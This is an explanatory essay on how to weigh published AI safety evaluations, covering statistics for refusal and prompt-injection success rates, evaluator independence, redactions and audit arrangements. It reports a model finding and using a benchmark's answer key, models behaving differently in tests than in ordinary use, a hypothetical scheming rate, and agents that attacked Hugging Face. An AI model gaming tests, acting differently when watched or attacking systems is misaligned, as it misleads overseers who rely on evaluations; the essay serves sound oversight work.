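- **Access and resources.** Did they have the model with its safeguards off, and how much time and computing power did they have? Readers may otherwise mistake a rushed search that found nothing for a thorough one.
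- **Selection and pay.** Who chose and paid them, and on what terms? A developer could hire evaluators who are likely to be lenient, and readers would take their approval as independent support.
- **Review.** Did anyone else check the work, and can outsiders send corrections?

Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. Twelve gave some information about the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background. Seven disclosed something about access or resources. Only three covered how the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. Even those three mostly described the people who provided human baselines, not the team running the evaluation.

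Outside evaluators did no better on this last point. All seven of their reports in the sample, including those by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI safety institute, scored zero for disclosing selection, pay and conflicts of interest. The scores measure only what was reported, so a report that disclosed it had no review could still get full marks for review. The zeros therefore show that readers had no way to check these evaluators for bias, and aren't evidence that the evaluators were biased.

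None of the 20 reports stated when its findings would go out of date, for instance after further training or a change to the product. A reader could easily keep citing a result after the system had changed.

Practice may be improving. SecureBio, whose virology test appears above, now publishes rules for its assessments, based partly on AEF-1, a standard it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio asks developers for a version close to the one they will release and another without safety filters or safety training. It promises to disclose which versions it tested, who funded the work and any other conflicts of interest, and to say in its public report if its access was inadequate. It also refuses funding that depends on the results.

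SecureBio's rules let developers see a report before publication and ask for confidential business information to be removed, but developers can't have a finding removed for being unfavourable. SecureBio must say whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. These rules are SecureBio's promises about its own conduct, and outsiders can check only some of them. For example, they can see whether a report names its funder, but they have to trust SecureBio's account of what it removed.

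## What published numbers can and cannot support

If a report gives the number of trials and the number of successes, a reader with just a calculator can work out how far chance could have moved the score. The result sometimes changes the reader's conclusion about the claim.

### A refusal rate of at least 95%

Take the claim that a model refuses at least 95% of a certain kind of harmful request. Suppose a tester picks 1,000 such requests at random and the model refuses 955. The observed rate is 95.5%, but a different 1,000 would probably have given a slightly different rate. A confidence interval is a range around the observed rate that allows for this variation.

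Intervals usually have a 95% confidence level, which is unrelated to the 95% in the claim. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) explain in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the level describes the method. If many testers each drew their own sample and calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. People often misread the level as the chance that one particular interval contains the true rate.

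The Wilson formula gives a good interval for results that are either a pass or a fail:

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here r is the observed rate, n is the number of requests, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 955 refusals, the interval is 95.3% plus or minus 1.3 points. The claim is supported if the whole interval is at or above 95%, contradicted if the whole interval is below 95%, and otherwise undecided. These are the three verdicts that Zhao uses for agents, applied here to a rate.

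| Refusals in 1,000 requests | 95% interval | "At least 95%" |
|---|---|---|
| 970 | 95.7% to 97.9% | Supported |
| 955 | 94.0% to 96.6% | Undecided |
| 900 | 88.0% to 91.7% | Contradicted |

A developer with the middle result could truthfully write that its model scored above the 95% threshold, but the result would not establish that the true rate is above 95%. If the observed rate stayed at 95.5%, the tester would need about 7,300 requests to support that claim about the true rate.

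A confidence interval matters when a claim covers more than the requests in the test. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94 of 97 requests, which meets a 95% threshold for the list that Moshood and colleagues used. If those requests are treated as a random sample of similar requests, the interval for the refusal rate is 91.3% to 98.9%. That range includes values below and above 95%, so the result doesn't settle whether the model meets the threshold for similar requests in general.

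### When the interval is too narrow

Many reports use a simpler textbook formula, r ± 1.96√(r(1 − r)/n), which works well only for large samples. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares it with the Wilson formula for a success rate of 88% in 30 cases. The textbook interval is 76.3% to 99.6%, and the Wilson interval is 71.9% to 95.5%. A developer that had promised at least 75% could claim success with the textbook interval but not with the Wilson interval. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, textbook intervals from samples of 100 contained the true rate 92.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%. They recommend the Wilson formula or a Bayesian method for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

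Both formulas assume the items are independent. Suppose the 1,000 requests are 100 requests, each worded in ten ways, and the wording never affects the answer. The tester then has only 100 independent results. A 97% refusal rate now gives an interval of 91.5% to 99.0%, so the result no longer supports the claim, but doesn't contradict it either. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of reading tests with several questions about one passage, where a difficult passage lowers the score on all its questions. A reader therefore needs to know how the tester produced the items as well as how many there were.

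The formulas also assume that the grader labelled every answer correctly. Suppose an automated grader counts 970 refusals in 1,000 answers, and people who check 100 of those refusals find that the model actually complied in three. If the rest have the same error rate, the true number of refusals is about 941, which is below 95%. The correction is uncertain too, because 3 errors in 100 is consistent with an error rate from 1.0% to 8.5%. The number of refusals could therefore be between about 888 and 960, before allowing for mistakes among the 30 other answers. That range includes 950, so the verdict changes from supported to undecided.

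Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends building this kind of correction into the analysis. Researchers often check that an automated grader mostly agrees with people, then treat its scores as human scores. In Arawjo's simulations, this produced false findings even when agreement was high, because a small but consistent bias can look like a real difference between two systems. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect". Reports should therefore include the human labels, or at least the result after correcting for the grader's errors, not just the level of agreement.

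### No failures in 100 trials

A developer may report that a model never failed a test. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this upper limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no failures in 100 trials, the limit is 2.95%. If users then sent a million requests of the same kind, as many as 29,500 failures would be consistent with the perfect test result. The true rate could also be zero, since 2.95% is a limit, not an estimate. A limit of one in a million would require about three million trials without a failure.

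The textbook formula is useless when a test finds no failures. As Bowyer and colleagues point out, its margin of error is then zero, which implies that the failure rate is exactly zero.

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the upper limit on the attack success rate is 2.3%, or about one in 44. This is a very good result, but it does not rule out a rate that would matter to a company whose agents visit thousands of untrusted pages a day.

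### Many attempts

Attackers can try again, just as a model can in a test that allows several attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Independence means each attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened before, but published results suggest this assumption is often wrong. The table compares the formula with tests by Gray Swan, a security firm, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

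| Model | Success in one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula's estimates are too high in every row, and rounding in the single-attempt rates can't explain the gap. This is probably because some attacks work much better than others. In an extreme case, if 5% of attacks always worked and the rest never did, the success rate would be 5% after either one attempt or a hundred, but the formula would give more than 99% for a hundred.

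The formula's estimate can also be too low, because an attacker may learn from each failure. A reader who has only a single-attempt rate can use the formula as a rough guide, but a measured rate for many attempts is much better evidence. Developers should publish one, because most readers would not guess that the 4.7% success rate for Opus 4.5 rises to 63% for an attacker prepared to try a hundred times.

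### Three of ten and six of ten

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints (saved versions) of Claude Mythos Preview. The main test was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the first checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Its later *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10.

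The success rate doubled, but the Wilson intervals are wide, at 10.8% to 60.3% for the first checkpoint and 31.3% to 83.2% for the newer one. A reader can compare the two directly with Fisher's exact test. If the checkpoints were equally capable and chance decided which nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, one checkpoint would beat the other by at least three successes about 37% of the time.

These runs alone therefore don't establish that the newer checkpoint is better at the task. To meet the usual 5% standard, the newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes in 10 attempts. The same success rates over 30 attempts each, 9 successes against 18, would also have been enough, since chance would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time. Arawjo's software doesn't calculate statistics for fewer than 15 items, a cutoff Arawjo chose partly by judgement.

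The runs also don't show that the checkpoints are equally capable. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. The first checkpoint had failed to complete it, which makes a real improvement more plausible. AISI also records how many steps a model completes, which is more informative than a pass or fail. The first checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and a full comparison would include the newer checkpoint's step count.

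Arawjo warns that checking whether two results' intervals overlap doesn't establish whether the results differ. In Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, for example, Claude Opus 4.1 with standard thinking gave harmless responses to 98.45% (± 0.46%) of requests that violated the company's usage policy, compared with 99.06% (± 0.36%) with extended thinking. The intervals overlap between 98.70% and 98.91%. But the rates differ by 0.61 percentage points, and if the results are independent, the margin of error for that difference is √(0.46² + 0.36²), or about 0.58. If the published margins are also 95% intervals, the difference is just large enough to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If both settings were tested on the same requests, it would be better to compare them request by request, which requires the individual results.

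Readers also need to know what "±" means. Assuming independent answers, the card's overall figure of 98.76% (± 0.29%) implies about 5,600 answers if 0.29% is the margin of a 95% interval. If 0.29% is one standard error, which is about half the margin of a 95% interval, the figure implies only about 1,460.

### Whether the test measures the risk

None of these calculations evaluate the test itself. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise without making the test more relevant. AISI could run The Last Ones a thousand times and measure the model's success rate on that network very precisely, but it would still have tested only one network.

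The network also has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, so the attack is easier than it would be against a well-defended company. But AISI limited how much text the model could process in each attempt, and expects the model would have done better with a higher limit. No confidence interval accounts for either effect.

AISI drew a suitably narrow conclusion. It wrote that Mythos Preview can, on its own, attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it has network access. AISI also wrote that it can't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

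A model can also fail a test for reasons other than the risk being tested, so a reader who sees only the result could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Cooling Tower is meant to test attacks on industrial control systems, and the first checkpoint couldn't complete it. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show the model was weak at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the simulation.

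Test items may also differ from real use. The Opus 4.1 figures come from single responses to requests in English, so the small margins don't cover other languages or a user who keeps pressing over a long conversation. The product around the model can matter even more. VentureBeat reports that one prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If the 200 attempts are treated as independent trials, they put an upper limit of 1.5% on the attack's success rate in the coding environment, but that limit is far too low for the graphical interface.

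Differences between tests also undermine comparisons between systems. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research by Chouldechova and colleagues, who found that differences in published attack success rates often reflect how researchers measured success rather than how good the attacks were. A reader should check that researchers tested both models with the same attacks, number of attempts and definition of success before concluding that one is safer.

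### When models behave differently in tests

*The Evaluation Differential*, published in May 2026, quantifies the gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use. The evaluation differential is the rate of some behaviour under test-like conditions minus its rate under conditions like ordinary use. The paper doesn't assume that the model is aware of anything. The measure includes differences from any cause, such as the way users phrase their requests.

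An average score can't show whether a model treats test-like requests differently from ordinary ones. Suppose two models receive the same harmful requests, half of them test-like and half ordinary. The first model refuses all the test-like requests and none of the ordinary ones, while the second refuses half of each. Both refuse 50% overall, and collecting more data of the same kind would not distinguish them, so a tester has to measure the two conditions separately.

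How much of a claim survives depends on what it asserts:

- A claim that a model can do something survives, because it did it at least once, but only for the conditions in which it did it.
- A claim about how often a model does something becomes weaker. If the tester knows which way the difference runs, the test result may still give an upper or lower limit for ordinary use.
- A claim that a rate is on the safe side of a threshold can turn out to be false. In the paper's invented example, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the limit is 10%. If scheming is 20 points more common in ordinary use, the true rate is 25%, and the model fails a limit that it seemed to meet easily.

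The same arithmetic applies to refusals. A model that refuses 97% of requests in a test (970 refusals) clears a 95% threshold by only 2 points. If it refuses 3 points less often in ordinary use, it misses the threshold.

To narrow a claim, the auditor first writes down its exact wording, the behaviour it concerns and any threshold. The auditor then rebuilds the test tasks to resemble ordinary use, runs them on the same version of the model, and measures the difference. The auditor reports the original claim and the narrower one side by side, with the reason for the change. If the auditor can't build a convincing everyday version of a task, it remains undetermined whether the claim holds in ordinary use.

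The paper applies this to BrowseComp, a test of web research on which Claude Opus 4.6 found and used the answer key. The score supports a claim about the model's performance under the benchmark's conditions, but not about how well it does ordinary research, where there is no answer key to find.

The paper contains no new measurements and relies on what AI companies had published, so nobody yet knows how well its procedure works in practice. A developer that alone decided what counts as ordinary use could also pick conditions in which its model behaves well, so the paper recommends that outsiders be able to challenge that decision.

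### Errors in the checks themselves

One way to check whether a benchmark measures what it should is to edit its questions. A change of wording should leave the score about the same, while a change of meaning should move it if the correct answer changes. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, show that mistakes in the software for such a check can produce believable but meaningless results. They ran into five kinds of failure in their own work:

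- **The edit never reaches the model.** In one version of their software, every change to the answer labels on two benchmarks disappeared before scoring. The scores would have looked perfectly stable because the questions were the same.
- **The software can't read the answers.** On one benchmark it could extract an answer from only 44% of a model's responses and marked the rest wrong. Edits that changed the style of the responses then seemed to change the model's accuracy.
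- **The scoring doesn't follow the benchmark's rules.** A score of 99% on a test of stereotypes looked like excellent fairness, but the software had counted the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer.
- **The error bars ignore the pairing.** Each edited question belongs with its original. Software that resamples the two separately gives an unreliable interval for the difference.
- **The measure doesn't suit the benchmark.** On a bias test, a fair model should give the same answer when the question names a different group. A measure that rewards change makes that model look as if the benchmark had failed.

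Li and colleagues ran a small study of two modest-sized models, using 200 questions from each of five safety benchmarks. They applied six checks to each of the ten combinations of model and benchmark. No combination qualified as confirmed evidence, but none could have, because the researchers had not yet fully implemented two of the checks. The result is therefore not evidence about the quality of the benchmarks. The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how common they are.

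A reader could not detect most of the failures from the final numbers. The researchers introduced one failure while fixing another, and noticed the new one only when they looked at the probabilities behind individual scores. They therefore ask auditors to publish a history of the errors they find, including each wrong number, how much the correction changed it, and which errors remain.

A reader needs records like these because the same score can rest on very different evidence. In *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, Solozobov (2026) gave a small demonstration using four existing sets of agent records, rating each on how much of the information needed to reconstruct a decision it contained. The records looked similar, but their ratings ranged from 0.458 to 0.833 on a scale from 0 to 1. An outsider can investigate a suspicious result if the tester kept every action and permission,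 but has to take it on trust if the tester kept only "attack blocked".

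## Evidence withheld from the public

A tester can keep complete records and still decline to publish them. Developers have good reasons to withhold some evidence, but each reason applies only to certain kinds of evidence.

### Reasons for secrecy

In October 2026, Anthropic said it can't share everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Developers also withhold evidence to keep tests usable and to protect their own security. The last column below is a judgement about typical cases, and a particular test may need more secrecy.

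| Reason | Evidence it can cover | What a developer can usually still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Weapons questions with answers, prompts that defeat safeguards | Scores, human scores, number of questions, pass mark |
| Spoiling the test | Questions and answer keys that later models might learn in training | A few sample questions, the grading method |
| Trade secrets | Training data and methods, computing power, model architecture | The version tested, the tools, the number of attempts |
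| Security | How monitors work and where they are weak | How the developer tested the monitors |

Sometimes the law prevents a developer from publishing evidence. Brundage and colleagues note that privacy law limits access to some datasets and that export controls may restrict whether foreign nationals can see certain information.

Trade secrets cause the most trouble for a reader because the secret can be the very evidence needed to check a claim. Claims that a new model is much like its predecessor, or that its training gave it no reason to deceive, depend on how the developer trained the model. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

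### Redactions that remove a claim's support

A redaction is a passage that the developer has removed from the public version. To judge its effect, a reader can suppose that the hidden passage contains whatever would most damage the claim and still be consistent with the visible text. If the claim would still hold, the public can check it despite the redaction. If it would not, the claim depends on evidence that the developer has hidden, and the public cannot determine whether it is true.

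Withholding evidence can prevent readers from checking one claim but not another in the same paragraph. For example, a developer might report that its model scored below the pass mark on 200 private questions, and conclude that the model can't help anyone build a weapon. If it publishes the score and the pass mark but not the questions, readers can check that the score is below the mark by more than chance would explain. They can't check the conclusion about weapons, because the questions might be poor tests of the relevant skill. If the developer instead withheld only the pass mark, a single number, readers couldn't check either claim.

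The number of visible redactions is a poor guide to how much evidence a report withholds, because some evidence is left out without any mark. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no specific redactions to comment on in that part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. But the section relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, which Anthropic only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying material. Reviewers' own reports can also have unmarked omissions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that several interesting details supporting its key claims were removed without any note showing where.

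### METR's four questions about redactions

A marked redaction with a stated reason establishes that something is missing, where it was, and why the developer says it removed it. The reader still has to trust that the reason fits the hidden text. Someone who has seen the full version can check this, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, sets out four criteria for doing so:

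- **Scope.** What kind of material did the company redact, and how much?
- **Justification.** Does METR agree with the reasons the company gave in public?
- **Balance.** Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
- **Materiality.** Do any of the redactions matter to METR's substantive disagreements with the report?

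Anthropic made five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found that one of the first four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and it would have labelled the public safety redaction "public safety and operational security". It thought that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside.

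The materiality question covers only whether hidden text matters to METR's disagreements with Anthropic, so a passage that persuaded METR to agree could pass. METR partly addressed this by adding that the redacted information had not greatly influenced its conclusions. It did not apply the four criteria to information that Anthropic shared with it privately and left out of the report altogether.

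### Attestation and confidential review

An attestation is a public statement by a third party about evidence that the public can't see. It shows that a named outsider saw the evidence and was willing to describe it. Readers must still trust that the outsider is competent and honest, and that the developer showed it everything relevant. They should also read the wording closely, because "we saw the experts' scores, and the report gives them correctly" is a much weaker claim than "we agree that the model is below the threshold".

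OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or provide additional evidence for, claims about safety. That definition doesn't clearly cover an assessment that contradicts a claim, although OpenAI also says that outside tests protect against blind spots.

In a confidential review, an outside reviewer examines the developer's argument and evidence and publishes a reasoned opinion. For the 2025 pilot sabotage report, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. For the 2026 report, METR received the unredacted text and a draft of Anthropic's internal critique, and asked for clarification on more than two dozen points.

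METR marked the places where private information had changed its assessment. In some, it had dropped an objection because of something Anthropic told it, so readers know that the answer satisfied METR but not what the answer was. A company's answer doesn't become independent evidence by being confidential. A reviewer who asks how a survey was worded and gets a written reply is still relying on the company, unless the reviewer can also see the survey.

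How much of this evidence reaches the public depends on the terms of the review. METR and Anthropic had a mutual non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication. Anthropic's main power was to redact sensitive information, and METR could say whether Anthropic had used it. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed the scale and training of its model, and said none of its major conclusions depended on the removed information.

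Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic could also block publication of the whole review. METR wants companies' future pre-publication checks to be limited to redactions. A veto matters even if it is never used, because readers may never learn of a review that a company blocked. In this case, Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so readers could have noticed if it never appeared.

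METR published two versions of the review, one for the draft it received in February and one for Anthropic's revision in March. METR recommends the first, because the second leaves out objections that Anthropic had since addressed. Someone who read only the second would think the original argument was stronger than it was.

Other developers have had similar control. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve the post. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR sent the companies a draft of the public version a week before publication but did not ask for their approval.

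### Commitments and proofs

Cryptography can remove the need for some of this trust, but only on narrow questions, such as whether a file has changed. To make a cryptographic commitment, the developer runs the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. The developer publishes the fingerprint and keeps the file private. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and with a sound hash function nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. If the developer later shows the file to an auditor or the public, whoever receives it can recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the published one.

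An outsider can sometimes work out the contents of a short file from its fingerprint. If the file contained only a pass mark in whole percentages, they could compute the fingerprints of all 101 possible marks and see which one matched. To prevent this, the developer combines the file *m* with a long random number *r*, publishes *c* = H(*r*, *m*), where H is the hash function, and reveals both *r* and *m* later.

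Publishing a fingerprint would let a developer fix its decision rule before a test without revealing the rule. It costs almost nothing, and none of the four reasons for secrecy counts against it. But the fingerprint shows only that the file existed when the developer published the fingerprint and has not changed since. The file's contents could still be false. A developer could also commit to ten different pass marks and reveal only the one its model met. To prevent this, it would have to list all its commitments and promise to reveal the contents of each by a certain date.

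A zero-knowledge proof can convince an outsider that a particular program, run on hidden inputs, produced a particular result. If a developer has published fingerprints of its model, test questions and grading program, it could prove, for example, that the model scored 31% on those questions without revealing either. Readers would no longer have to trust the developer's arithmetic or its word about which version it ran. They would still have to trust that the questions measure the danger, that the answer key is right, that the developer didn't prove only its most favorable run, and that customers get the same model.

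The main practical obstacle is that producing a proof takes far more computing power than running the program, which is a serious problem when a large model must generate thousands of long answers. Brundage and colleagues include cryptographic records of training among the methods for their two highest levels of assurance, which they considered technically and organisationally infeasible in January 2026.

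Secure enclaves are a more practical compromise. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer chip where a program can run without the machine's owner seeing its data. This lets an evaluator test a developer's model without seeing the model itself or revealing the test questions to the developer. Both sides have to trust the chip and the software running on it. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials had covered only small systems not in commercial use.

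### AI Assurance Levels

Two reviewers can both report that they "found no problems" after very different amounts of checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an auditor took on trust. Their cost figures are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor still assumes | Rough cost |
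|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in documents | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Careless practice, selective reporting of good results | The areas sampled are typical, and the company isn't deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
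| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | No unknown way of evading the checks exists | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests on several versions of a model, with the filters on and off, and read a limited set of internal documents. At AAL-2, they also repeat a sample of the company's own tests, read records of its decisions and interview staff in several departments. They check that the model they are examining is the one customers get.

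The higher levels also cover more of the company. An auditor can be right about the main product but miss a riskier model that only staff use. A filter setting can change after the audit, or a company can protect its product well while leaving the model's files exposed to theft. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to state the conditions they depend on and to lapse when those conditions change. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

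They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be achievable in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

A level describes how strong the checking was, not whether the result was good. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor. The scheme is most useful for lowering expectations about the weaker levels. A reader who sees "AAL-1" knows that the auditor could not have detected intentional concealment, which the reader could not learn from a phrase like "independently audited".

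### Limiting the claim to the evidence

While Brundage and colleagues ask how to give outsiders more access to the evidence, Vishwarupe and colleagues ask what a developer may still claim if nobody outside can see it. They wrote their rules for papers submitted to NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, but the principle could also apply to system cards.

| Tier | When it applies | What the author must provide | What the claim can support |
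|---|---|---|---|
| 1, public | Publication creates no material risk | Everything needed to rerun the test | A full empirical conclusion |
| 2, controlled | Publication is risky, but confidential review is possible | Full access for reviewers, and a public summary with reasons for redactions | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| 3, restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | A public explanation of why | Background only |

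The third tier, for results that no outsider can review, is the strictest. An author may mention such a result but may not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold, that its safeguards are adequate or that the evidence supports a release. Authors would choose a tier for each claim, and reviewers could challenge the choice.

In an invented example of the second tier, a developer tests its model on 2,400 secret prompts and claims that it does not cross a threshold for weapons risk. A confidential panel studies the prompts, the grading and the reason for the threshold, then publishes a short statement that the claim is adequately supported within its stated scope. The statement lists three caveats: the automated grader disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample of 200 prompts, nobody tested the model as an agent, and nobody measured the effect of the model recognising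 a test.

That statement is much more informative than a simple approval, but the public still couldn't tell whether the grader's disagreements with people could reverse the verdict. If the 8% held for the whole test, the grader would have disagreed with people on about 190 answers. The effect on the verdict depends on how far the model was from the threshold, which the example's public summary doesn't give.

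The proposal has an obvious gap for model releases, because a conference can reject a paper or attach a warning label, but a company can put the same claim in a system card without asking anyone. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review. That incentive may work for research papers, but a company under pressure to release a model has little need for a conference's approval. A regulator could adopt the rule for releases, though it would have to decide what to do with a model whose only evidence of safety falls into the third tier.

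### What embedded evaluators may publish

Embedding evaluators inside AI companies is the most ambitious attempt so far to let outsiders see confidential evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence".

According to The Indian Express, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

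Anthropic's terms for METR, announced on 15 October, come close to Amodei's promise. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, so the arrangement falls short of the full access that AAL-3 requires. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions without revealing the redacted material.

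Even so, narrow redactions can hide much of the important information, as they did in METR's first assessment under this arrangement. Readers can see METR's conclusion and its complaint, but they have only an attestation for much of the supporting evidence.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report, has the lowest of three grades of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio's rule against removing unfavourable findings protects readers only if its review is published. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. Evaluators in the middle grade can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute.

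The terms of OpenAI's November agreements, which thezvi quotes, differ between evaluators:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.
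- **Transluce** has six weeks and can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

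thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they break a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's employee-level access. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, and can speak only to certain staff. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the agreements as a retreat, and say the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden. They have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support at least part of their complaint, because an employee's account of a problem can't reach the public on its own.

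### Trusting the reviewer instead

All these arrangements except the cryptographic ones require the public to trust a reviewer as well as, or instead of, the developer. Whether this is an improvement depends largely on who chooses the reviewer, who pays, and what the reviewer stands to lose by being critical.

Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators. Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. An open letter from evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty may do excellent work, but if its report is mild, readers can't tell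 whether that is because Anthropic is safe or because Anthropic is a valued client.

Reviewers that take no money from a developer still need its cooperation. METR acknowledges that it depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that it therefore set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions in its Frontier Risk Report. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, said that OpenAI's comments led them to edit the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though they stood by their findings. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced what they wrote and redacted. These disclosures make METR easier to trust, but they also show that a reviewer can soften a report even when the developer has no veto over it.

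Both proposals try to reduce this dependence. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues call for several auditors, funding from a source other than the company, and an oversight body that reads the unredacted reports. Vishwarupe and colleagues would have the conference assign the reviewers, so that authors can't look for a lenient one. Panel members would step aside if they had written a paper with an author in the past five years or received money from the developer in the past two. These rules would further shrink a small pool of experts. In one passage, the Vishwarupe paper restricts the panel to academics and staff of government institutes, but its detailed protocol also admits evaluators such as METR, which work closely with developers.

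Expert time is probably a bigger constraint than money. For a company at California's $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue. Vishwarupe and colleagues allow 40 to 60 hours for each paper, split among five to seven people, or roughly 6 to 12 hours per person. That may be enough to judge a well-organised file, but it leaves little time to find out that the file is incomplete. The Hugging Face investigators had planned two days at OpenAI and needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

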